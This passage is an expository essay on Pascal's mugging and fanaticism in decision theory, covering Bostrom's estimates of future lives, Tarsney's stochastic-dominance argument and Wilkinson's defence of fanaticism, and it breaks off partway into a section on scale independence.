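# Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging: should tiny probabilities of astronomical numbers of future lives drive decisions?

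## The future-lives figures and the mugger's offer

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that a standard rule for weighing risks implies his victim should pay. Fanaticism is the more general principle that a tiny chance of something sufficiently good is better than any modest good one could have for certain. Both bear on a well-known argument about human extinction, which also relies on multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of future lives.

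The standard rule is to maximise expected value. Decision theorists call a risky option a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A lottery's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5 lives, so under the rule it is better than saving 4 people for certain.

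The rule needs a measure of value, and the extinction argument usually uses the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. Twice as many equally good lives are then twice as good, no matter when those people live. Because this sum has no upper limit, a large enough number of lives can make up for any probability above zero, however small.

### Where the figures come from

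An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated how many lives such a catastrophe would prevent. His smallest figure covers only biological humans on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten quadrillion) lives of a century each. For scale, Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived.

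Bostrom's larger figures assume that humanity settles other star systems and that most future minds run on computers. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) set out the method, which is to divide the computing power that one star could supply by that of a human brain, then multiply by the number of stars. The 2013 paper uses 10^42 operations per second for a star and 10^17 for a brain, so each star could run 10^25 minds at once. Over a stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, each star would support 5 × 10^34 years of experience. With roughly 2 × 10^19 stars in reach, the total is 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

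A year later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used the same method with different inputs and arrived at 10^58 lives, a million times the earlier figure.

| Assumption | 10^52 lives (2013) | 10^58 lives (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | about 2 × 10^19 (implied by the total) | up to 2 × 10^20 |
| Operations per second, per star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Useful life of a star | 5 billion years | 10^18 seconds, about 30 billion years |
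| Operations per second, per mind | 10^17 | 10^18 |

Most of the growth comes from the second row. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined each star inside a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors that captures most of the star's output, with computers running close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. He also assumed that no other civilisation has claimed those stars. Without digital minds, the book's estimate is about 10^35 lives on habitable planets, or 10^43 if people also live in artificial space habitats.

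Bostrom presents these totals as lower bounds on what a technologically mature civilisation could achieve, and they give little indication of how likely that is. Newberry estimated the expected number of future lives, allowing for the chance of failure, at about 10^30, or 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about space settlement and digital minds. One reader of a 2026 online reprint of Bostrom's passage pointed out that digital beings might be copyable, practically immortal or more like swarms than like persons, so a count of human-sized lives may be the wrong measure. That objection doesn't apply to the figure of 10^16, which is large enough for the arguments that follow.

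### Two multiplications

Bostrom drew two conclusions from his 2013 figures. The first is that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, since 10^-8 multiplied by 10^16 lives is 10^8 lives.

Bostrom's second conclusion starts from 10^52 lives and gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50. The cut in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, so the product is 10^30 lives. Bostrom, however, prints "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 and understates his result by a factor of ten billion. The slip doesn't damage his argument, because 10^20 lives is already about a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. But it is a little unnerving that an error of ten orders of magnitude makes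 no difference to the recommendation.

Bostrom hedged the conclusion, writing that one "might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs a guaranteed good such as saving a billion lives. In a note, he added that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories of this kind, and referred the reader to a dialogue he had published four years earlier.

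### The wallet

In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000, a sum he doubts the mugger has.

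The mugger then changes his story and says he has magical powers that can grant any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^-15) to the mugger having these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) to his having them and also keeping whatever promise he makes tonight. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even in expectation on a promise of 10^16 days. The mugger promises 10^18. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, minus the one day the wallet is worth, which leaves Pascal 99 days ahead, so he hands over the wallet.

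Pascal accepts every assumption the mugger's argument needs. He maximises expected value, counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, has no aversion to risk, and does not discount the future. The real Pascal's wager recommended belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, and many philosophers suspect that the argument fails because of that infinity. Bostrom's mugger avoids this objection by insisting that his powers are finite.

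The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, which has a nastier version. The stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

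Yudkowsky chose a number like 3↑↑↑↑3 because of a problem it raises for Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that generates it. A very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can add another arrow and vastly raise the stakes while barely lowering the probability. Yudkowsky worried that a machine built to follow the formula would take seriously a threat that a person would laugh off. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

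### Doubting the mugger

Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests a natural defence, which is to believe someone less the more he promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 forum post, attributes this reply to the philosopher Peter Baumann and objects to it. The reply works for money, which muggers can run out of. But if the mugger appeals to magic, the same magic would deliver a thousand days or a quadrillion, so the victim should mainly doubt whether the magic is real.

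It still seems reasonable for the probability to fall somewhat as the promise grows, since a liar also gains by promising more. But if the chance of delivery falls more slowly than the promise grows, a large enough promise still makes accepting the offer the better choice in expectation. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to test this. Instead of giving every promise the same probability, their Pascal sets the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)). The expected gain is x times that chance, which stays below a millionth of a day whatever the mugger promises.

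The mugger answers that for any promise of x days, his Boss will arrange for 2^x more muggers to silently make the same promise. Pascal's expected gain is now a sum that grows without limit, even after he divides it by a thousand quadrillion to reflect his disbelief in the Boss. He can avoid this result with a formula that lowers the probabilities faster, with 2^x in the denominator. The mugger accepts the mathematics but asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula, other than wanting to keep his wallet. Pascal has none, and I think this exchange defeats any defence that adjusts the probabilities only after seeing the offer.

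*Pascal's mugging*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives one version of a more principled penalty, in which the chance that any given person has the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. The reasoning is that when one decision determines the fate of N people, few people can be the decider and nearly everyone must be among the N. Under this rule, a bigger threat doesn't help the mugger, because each extra zero in the number of victims adds a zero to the odds against him. The drawback is that the resulting doubt is very hard to overcome. Someone who starts at 1 in 10^16 needs evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10^16 before it becomes as likely as not, whether the claim comes from an honest scientist with a vaccine or someone claiming magical powers.

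Hiller and Hasan prefer a different defence, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, according to which some other god might reward unbelievers. Perhaps another stranger will grant 10^18 happy days to people who keep their wallets. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but if there are many symmetric, unmentioned possibilities that favour keeping the wallet, Pascal may discount the mugger's offer.

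The main question is whether the possibilities are symmetric. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a slight tendency of that sort is enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation. With 10^18 days on offer, a net difference in probability of 10^-18 is worth a whole day, which is what the wallet is worth. For the possibilities to cancel, the opposing probabilities must therefore match Pascal's 10^-16 to within 1%, or to within a thousandth of 1% if the mugger multiplies his promise by a thousand. Infinite rewards cancel more easily because they are all the same size.

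### Balfour's mugger

The discussion so far has depended on the mugger being a magician. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces him with a man in a pub who has read the literature on existential risk. The man shows a descendant of Pascal the estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth and says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, he says, the vaccine will be ready in time.

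Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story, given the plague, one in a million. The combined probability is 10^-15, which multiplied by 10^16 lives gives 10 expected lives for one pint. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and he puts the chance at 99%, so the mugger cuts the value to 0.1 lives. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200, an error that understates his own case), and Pascal buys the drink.

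The claim that probability should fall as the promise grows applies only weakly here, because the mugger did not invent the figure of 10^16 lives and Pascal knew it before he stated his credences. However, the mugger cannot keep raising his offer if he counts only lives on Earth, so ordinary disbelief regains some of its force. At a credence of 10^-22, the expected value of the pint is a millionth of a life, or about half an hour. But it is hard to justify being that confident about a brewery's finances.

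Pascal's point about later extinction is stronger than he realises. A 99% chance of dying out over a billion years amounts to a constant risk of only about one in two million per century. If the risk is instead 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10^11 lives, and the pint is worth two days of somebody's life. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, and he begins with cumulative risk. Accounting for this risk makes the mugger's offer worth much less, though two days of life may still be a bargain at £2.

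Balfour also addresses the balancing reply. His mugger warns Pascal that every choice now carries some risk of extinction. Driving to one shop rather than another, for example, might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story in favour of that shop, whose soothing blue branding might calm a future politician, and proposes to treat the two as equal. The mugger replies that having a story on each side does not make them equally probable, and that with 10^16 lives at stake, a difference in probability of 10^-16 is worth one life in expectation.

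Pascal has the stronger argument about the shops, because he has no evidence about which route is safer for humanity, and treating the risks as equal is a fair way to represent that. The balancing reply is harder to defend in the case of the pint, because the stranger's testimony points in one direction, however weakly. The reply doesn't apply when someone has good evidence that an action makes extinction less likely.

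### Fanaticism without the mugger

The muggings challenge a more general principle called fanaticism. In the now usual form, which Kowalczyk gives in *Saving Fanaticism*, this is the view that for every finite good x and every probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.

The principle lets y depend on x and p, so it doesn't require a single prize that beats everything. Expected value and the total view together imply fanaticism, because any y larger than x divided by p is enough. In the alley, x was one day and p was 10^-16, so any promise above 10^16 days was enough. One can avoid fanaticism by capping value or ignoring very small probabilities, but each approach has its own problems. Bostrom had earlier used "fanaticism" for a narrower idea in which y is infinite. Kowalczyk also notes that the principle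 concerns which option is better, and that concluding anyone ought to choose that option takes a further step.

Fanaticism takes the probability as given and leaves open how anyone could know one so small. Kowalczyk thinks this explains some of our unease. Suppose a reliable expert reports that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, an expected 1.25 lives. If her estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation lies anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and a donor cannot tell whether the gift is better than saving one person for certain. This uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate near the break-even point, but not when someone can raise the number of lives a hundredfold, because the range then runs from 25 to 225.

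Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, goes further and argues that a fanatic can turn muggers away. He compares two offers, each costing pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the expected values are equal. He would refuse the first offer and accept the second, and suspects many people would do the same. A cutoff for small probabilities cannot support both choices, because both chances are tiny.

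Kaczmarek distinguishes the cases by how much of our understanding of the world would have to be wrong. Ten heads in a row is improbable, but it wouldn't give us reason to revise our physics. He first considers letting people ignore any outcome that is far enough from their best model of the world, but this fails when they are torn between models. Suppose a home-made device destroys the world if string theory is true and does nothing if a rival theory is true. Someone who gives each theory even odds must not switch it on, however bizarre the disaster would be under the rival theory. So Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish only if it occurs solely in models that together receive a tiny share of one's credence. Interdimensional magic is outlandish in this sense, but snow in Los Angeles is not. He holds that a rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes.

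Kaczmarek's principle is a permission, and Kaczmarek leans towards letting people gamble on magic if they like. It doesn't protect anyone from a warlord who is simply lying. It does stop the mugger from making up for an implausible story by enlarging the reward, and Kaczmarek expects even a mugger with a mundane story to turn to fantasy eventually, because one individual can realistically do only so much. Balfour's man in the pub is a harder case because he gets to 10^16 lives with a pathogen, a vaccine and an unpaid bill, none of which breaks a law of nature. A fanatic who accepts the principle still has to work out what the pint is worth.

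## One life for certain or a long shot at the future: Tarsney's test

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a chance p of securing Bostrom's future of 10^52 lives. The long shot has the higher expected value whenever p is above 10^-52. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looked for a rule that requires people to take sensible risks but lets them turn this one down if p is small enough. He thinks either choice should be rationally permissible when p is 10^-30.

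### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. Tarsney illustrates this with a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket dominates, even though it does worse if the coin lands heads. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $0 and have an even chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

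Nearly all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. The Tails ticket gives at least as good a chance as the Heads ticket of getting whatever sum a person hopes for. Even the best-known rivals of expected utility theory include this rule, among them Lara Buchak's, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Tarsney proposes the much stronger principle that an option is permissible if and only if no available alternative dominates it. Taken alone, this looks far too lax, because it lets someone pass up a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 51% chance of saving 10, since the second option is slightly more likely to save anyone at all. Standard expected utility theory is lax in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, it lets utility be any increasing function of total welfare,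 so twice the welfare need not have twice the utility. Tarsney replies that such examples leave out the rest of the world.

### How background uncertainty creates dominance

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if the whole world contains more value in it. Nobody knows how much value exists that the present choice doesn't affect, and this is called background uncertainty. Tarsney assumes that this background value is statistically independent of an option's own payoff and adds to it.

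Consider a gamble that saves two lives or costs one, at even odds, when the alternative is to do nothing. In isolation neither option dominates, since only the gamble can gain two lives and only doing nothing rules out a loss. Now add an unknown background total and ask how the gamble affects the chance that the world reaches some level x:

- If the background is less than x by no more than two lives, winning brings the world up to x.
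- If the background is at x or less than one life above it, losing takes the world below x.

Because winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x whenever the background is more likely to lie in the two-life interval below x than in the one-life interval above it. If that holds for every x, the gamble dominates.

When x is well above the most likely background total, this condition is easily met, because the interval below x is both wider and nearer the peak of the distribution. When x is very low, the interval below it is still twice as wide, but it is further from the peak, so the probability density there is lower. The condition is still met if the density never changes by more than a factor of two over three lives.

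Suppose the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero and follows a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back. Its density changes by less than 2% over three lives. Doing nothing then gives a 50% chance of a total of at least zero, instead of guaranteeing it, and the gamble raises that chance to about 50.15%. The gamble also improves the chance of reaching every other level.

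The tails must be exponential or heavier because failure at even one level, however remote, rules out dominance. In a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same proportion with each step from the centre, but in a normal distribution it falls by a larger proportion each time, so the one-life interval eventually outweighs the two-life interval beyond it. For a normal distribution with the same 95% range, this happens about 31,000 lives below the centre, which is more than 120 standard deviations out and extremely unlikely to occur.

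### The two theorems

Tarsney generalises this in two theorems. Let Δ(x) be the probability that option O's own payoff is at least x, minus the probability that option P's own payoff is at least x. Δ⁺ is the size of this difference where it is positive, and Δ⁻ is its size where it is negative. The area under Δ⁺ is O's expected upside compared with P, and the area under Δ⁻ is its expected downside.

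The Sufficiency Theorem says that O dominates P if the ratio of upside to downside is greater than r, the largest factor by which the background density β changes over a distance equal to the range of possible payoffs:

∫Δ⁺(x)dx / ∫Δ⁻(x)dx > r ⇒ O dominates P

In the gamble above, the upside is 1, the downside is 0.5 and the range is three lives, which gives the factor of two again. If the tails are exponential or heavier, stretching the background distribution brings r down towards 1. So the option with the higher expected value will dominate if the background is uncertain enough.

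According to the Necessity Theorem, O can dominate P only if its largest improvement in the chance of its own payoff reaching some level exceeds the largest reduction that its downside causes in the chance of the world's total reaching some level:

O dominates P ⇒ max Δ(x) > max ∫Δ⁻(x − y)β(y)dy

For a long shot against a certain good, the left side is p. Enlarging the prize changes neither side, so there is a probability, the dominance threshold, below which no prize is large enough for the long shot to dominate.

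Tarsney calculated what the theory requires in a variant of the gamble that loses one life with probability 0.5, succeeds with probability p and otherwise has no effect. He used the Laplace background described above and, for comparison, a Cauchy distribution with the same 95% range but much heavier tails.

| Lives saved on success | Expected value favours the gamble above | It dominates above (Laplace) | It dominates above (Cauchy) |
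|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p = 0.25 | p ≈ 0.2523 | p ≈ 0.2597 |
| 2,000 | p = 0.00025 | p ≈ 0.0030 | p ≈ 0.0095 |

With two lives at stake, dominance requires a probability only slightly higher than expected value does, but with 2,000 at stake the required probability is twelve times as high as under expected value. Adding more lives barely changes the dominance requirement, which stays at about 0.3% in the Laplace case even for 10^52 lives.

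### One life against 10^52

When the prize is enormous, the dominance threshold is roughly the certain good divided by the spread of the background. Tarsney measures spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. If the donor can save one life for certain and the spread is 10^9 lives, the threshold is about 10^-9. A chance of 10^-30 is far below it, so the donor may decline the long shot, even though its expected value is 10^22 lives. The theory would forbid declining only if the spread were at least about 10^30 lives.

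Tarsney's argument supports taking the long shot above the threshold more strongly than it supports the freedom to decline it below. Above the threshold, the argument relies only on the widely accepted rule against choosing dominated options, so it applies even to a very cautious donor, provided she cares about the total. Below it, her freedom to decline depends on Tarsney's claim that rationality requires nothing more than avoiding dominated options, and anyone who maximises expected value will reject that claim.

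Whether Pascal must give Bostrom's mugger his wallet depends on the spread. At 20,000 days to a life, a spread of 10^9 lives is 2 × 10^13 days, so the threshold for a wallet worth one happy day is about 5 × 10^-14. Pascal's credence of 10^-16 is well below that, so he may keep his wallet. If the spread is 10^12 lives instead, the threshold falls to about 5 × 10^-17 and he has to hand the wallet over. Tarsney accepts results of this kind. He thinks that if a seemingly Pascalian gamble turns out to be dominant, we should conclude that the case for taking it is stronger than we realised.

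### How uncertain is the background?

Tarsney considers 10^9 lives a conservative lower bound and thinks the true spread may be far larger. He roughly estimates that more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived on Earth so far, and he doubts that we know even whether their average welfare was positive or negative. We know even less about life on other planets. If animals count for much, a spread of 10^9 looks far too small, and each tenfold increase in the spread lowers the threshold tenfold. He offers no upper estimate, so we can be less sure than the worked example suggests that declining at 10^-30 is permissible.

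His reasons for heavy tails are more convincing. There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and Tarsney takes from cosmology a prior on which the probability density of a volume V is proportional to V^(-5/3). Doubling the volume then divides the density by only about 3.2, no matter how large the universe already is, whereas an exponential tail would fall much faster. Someone who is unsure which distribution is right also ends up with heavy tails if they give even a little credence to a heavy-tailed one, because far enough out the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all the probability.

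Heavy tails also cause problems for expected value theory. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence supports a distribution over the future's value that neither expected value theory nor its existing extensions can evaluate. Stochastic dominance avoids this problem because it compares options by their probability of reaching each level of value, without taking an average.

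But the universe may well be infinite, and it could then contain infinite value whatever we do. If we simply add up value, saving one more life adds nothing to an infinite total. Tarsney replies that we can still rank some options by dominance. Suppose two options each carry a 45% chance of infinite value and a 45% chance of infinite disvalue, but in the remaining 10% the first yields 11 units and the second 10. Expected value is undefined for both, but the first option dominates. This works only if the universe might be finite and the choice doesn't change the chances of the infinite outcomes. Extending the theory to a universe that is certainly infinite requires a way to rank infinite worlds, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

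### Strangers in distant galaxies

It is odd that uncertainty about creatures in distant galaxies, whom the donor can never affect, should determine whether she may save the one life. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah must choose once between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500, with nothing otherwise. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. He then adds a magic box that, after the choice, will give Methuselah a random number of extra years, happy if positive and unhappy if negative. The number is drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000.

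The certain option now gives Methuselah only a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so it now seems clear that he should take it, even though the box is unrelated to his choice. On the total view, a year of happy life counts the same whoever lives it, so the lives of distant strangers can have the same effect as the box.

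This is a good reply for someone who cares about the total. It has much less force for a donor who cares about the difference she makes, because her certain option still saves exactly one life. A reader of *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a plain-language account of the paper, also objects that the theory gives up one of utilitarianism's attractions, which is that people a choice cannot affect are irrelevant to it.

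In the reader's example, with names added, one option gives Ann one unit of welfare if a coin lands heads, and the other gives her half a unit if it lands tails. The first option dominates. But if Bob gets one unit on heads whichever option we choose, the first option yields a total of 2 on heads and 0 on tails, and the second yields 1 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Only the second guarantees at least half a unit, so the first no longer dominates, and Tarsney's rule permits the second option, although it is worse for Ann and no better for Bob. Bob's welfare isn't background in Tarsney's sense, because it depends on the same coin as Ann's, but the rule still applies to the total.

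Another reader of the *Layman's Summary* objects that the theory permits too much when there is little background uncertainty. In a choice between a certain loss of 10 units and an even chance of losing 10^20, neither option dominates if there is no background uncertainty, because the gamble might lose nothing. The theory therefore permits the gamble, even though it looks plainly terrible. If the background uncertainty has a spread of 10^9, the certain loss easily dominates, and the theory correctly rules out the gamble. The explanation is still hard to believe, since risking 10^20 lives on a coin toss would surely be wrong even if we knew exactly how everyone else in the universe was doing.

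*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), a blog post on the paper, calls fully replacing expected value "absurd" but recommends dominance as a backup where expected values fail. Tarsney describes a more modest position, which keeps expected utility theory and adds that background uncertainty makes its different versions agree in most ordinary choices. That position survives the coin-toss objection, but it no longer permits everyone to decline the long shot at 10^-30. Tarsney (2025) lists another paper on moral choice under background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

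### Why sceptics should be permissivists

Tarsney's dominance rule is a form of permissivism, the view that in such cases one may either take the tiny chance or decline it. Anti-fanatics hold the stronger view that one should sometimes decline, however large the prize. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023; journal version 2025), Tarsney argues that this stronger view leads to contradiction.

He begins by noting that someone who works to prevent extinction is rarely humanity's only hope. More often the risk is already middling, and the work lowers it very slightly, much as one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Anyone who objects to trading a certain good for a tiny probability of a much greater one should object equally to trading it for a tiny change in a middling probability. This gives general anti-fanaticism, which says there is some improvement and some small probability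 for which we should always prefer adding the improvement to every outcome over shifting that much probability, or less, from any outcome to any better one.

Tarsney shows that this conflicts with three principles:

- **Acyclicity:** someone who prefers B to A, C to B and D to C does not also prefer A to D, and likewise for longer chains.
- **Minimal dominance:** if one outcome is better than another, we should prefer getting the better one for certain.
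- **No best or worst outcome:** for every outcome there is a better one and a worse one.

An anti-fanatic who treats a probability of one third as negligible illustrates the conflict. That threshold is unrealistically high, but it keeps the example short. The numbers below are how many times the improvement has occurred in each of three equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
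|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state and then removes four from a single state. The anti-fanatic always prefers a sure improvement to avoiding a loss that has a negligible probability, so she prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But A gives four improvements for certain and D gives three, so by minimal dominance she also prefers A to D, and her preferences form a cycle. With a more sensible cutoff of 10^-15, the cycle has about 10^15 steps. Tarsney grants that such a long cycle would be hard for anyone to exploit, but he still considers it a serious problem.

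The argument also affects two standard ways of avoiding fanaticism, capping utility and ignoring extreme outcomes. A cap limits the appeal of a single enormous prize. But if humanity is already likely to have a future close to the cap, saving one more life adds almost nothing in most outcomes, and even a tiny cut in extinction risk can be worth more. Ignoring the most extreme 0.01% of outcomes at each end makes no difference when the risk of extinction is 50% and the choice would lower it slightly. Tarsney constructs a discounting rule that satisfies general anti-fanaticism, but it produces the cycle.

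None of this proves fanaticism. To argue for it from the same table, Tarsney has to strengthen acyclicity to transitivity and add completeness, the assumption that a rational person can rank any two options or judge them equal. He is inclined to reject completeness, and even with it, the argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism that is compatible with capped utility.

He therefore advises people who dislike fanaticism to leave some preferences incomplete. Someone might start with no preference among the four prospects except for A over D. If she swaps A for B and then B for C, she commits at each swap to ranking her new prospect at least as high as A. She then refuses to swap C for D, because D is worse than A. The 2020 dominance rule lacks this safeguard. Without background uncertainty, and applied to each swap separately, it would let her move step by step from four certain improvements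 to three.

Tarsney concedes that taking caution this far might be unreasonable, and the only reason he gives to prefer permissivism to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive. Incomplete preferences may have problems of their own. Tarsney has since written *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears.

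## Malaria nets or speculative research: Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Tarsney rejects anti-fanaticism but doesn't endorse fanaticism. Wilkinson endorses it in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). He argues that the long shot is the better option, and he doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value.

In Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One distributes bednets where malaria is endemic, and the money is certain to prevent one death. The other researches how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful human minds forever, an idea that goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson. There is a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful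 lives that would not otherwise exist.

Expected value favours the research, though Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition. Fanaticism concerns finite prizes, so the infinite prize isn't essential. If a tiny chance of some finite number of lives is better than saving one for certain, the same chance of infinitely many must be better still.

### Two ways to refuse

A donor who prefers the nets could cap utility. Suppose she gives a total of n happy lives a utility of n/(n + 10^12), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If we count only the lives at stake, saving one life has a utility of about 10^-12. A prize with a 1 in 10^100 chance adds less than 10^-100 to expected utility, however large it is, so the nets have a much higher expected utility. Wilkinson notes that many economists favour capped utility.

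She could instead ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a cutoff. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed this in 1777, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. Smith's preferred version wouldn't help here, because in a lottery with finitely many outcomes it sets the cutoff below the probability of the least likely outcome.

A fixed cutoff also has odd results. It gives no weight to a free chance of saving a life if that chance is small enough. Its results also depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Someone who ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 100 million would see no value in a lottery with a billion equally likely prizes, all different and excellent.

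### Intuition, imprecision and the shortness of life

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one.

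These results are a good reason not to treat 1% as zero. They are less informative about 1 in 10^100. They also weaken Wilkinson's own case, since some of his premises rely on intuitions about chances just as remote.

Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. If we may ignore outcomes with probability zero, we may also ignore those with probabilities below some small ε. Wilkinson answers that this new rule needs a margin of error too, which lets us ignore outcomes with probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. If the tolerance has to stop somewhere, zero is the least arbitrary place, because no chance differs in kind from some chance.

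Monton objects that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win at one-in-a-quadrillion odds. Wilkinson grants that this matters when people choose for themselves, but argues that morality concerns how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of countless people, perhaps infinitely many.

This reply works only with a very large number of people. If 8 billion people each took an independent gamble at 1 in 10^30, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 10^20. The reply fits Dyson's Wager even less well, because its gambles aren't independent, and every donor loses if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computing.

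### Twenty-one million small steps

Wilkinson's first positive argument, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, begins with saving one life for certain. A 0.999999 chance of saving 10^10 lives seems clearly better. The next step multiplies the probability by 0.999999 again and raises the number of lives saved to 10^(10^10). After about 21 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion, and after about 230 million it is below 1 in 10^100. If every step is an improvement, the final lottery is better than saving one life for certain.

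The argument has two premises. The first is transitivity, which means that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The second, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, is that there is some fixed proportional cut in probability, even if only a very slight one, that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for.

Both ways of refusing the long shot violate Minimal Tradeoffs. The donor with capped utility accepts the first two steps and refuses the third, because with 10^(10^10) lives on offer she is already so close to her cap that no larger prize is worth giving up a millionth of her chance. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion accepts more than 20 million steps before refusing.

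Wilkinson concedes that a reader may find it easier to give up Minimal Tradeoffs than to accept fanaticism, and Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, likewise note that an opponent can deny a premise of this kind. The argument does show that anyone who rejects fanaticism must also reject at least one of its premises. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that a theory must be reckless (their word for fanatical), be timid, or deny transitivity. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of winning a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

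### Scale or sensitivity

The second argument is a dilemma based on Scale Independence, the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number.

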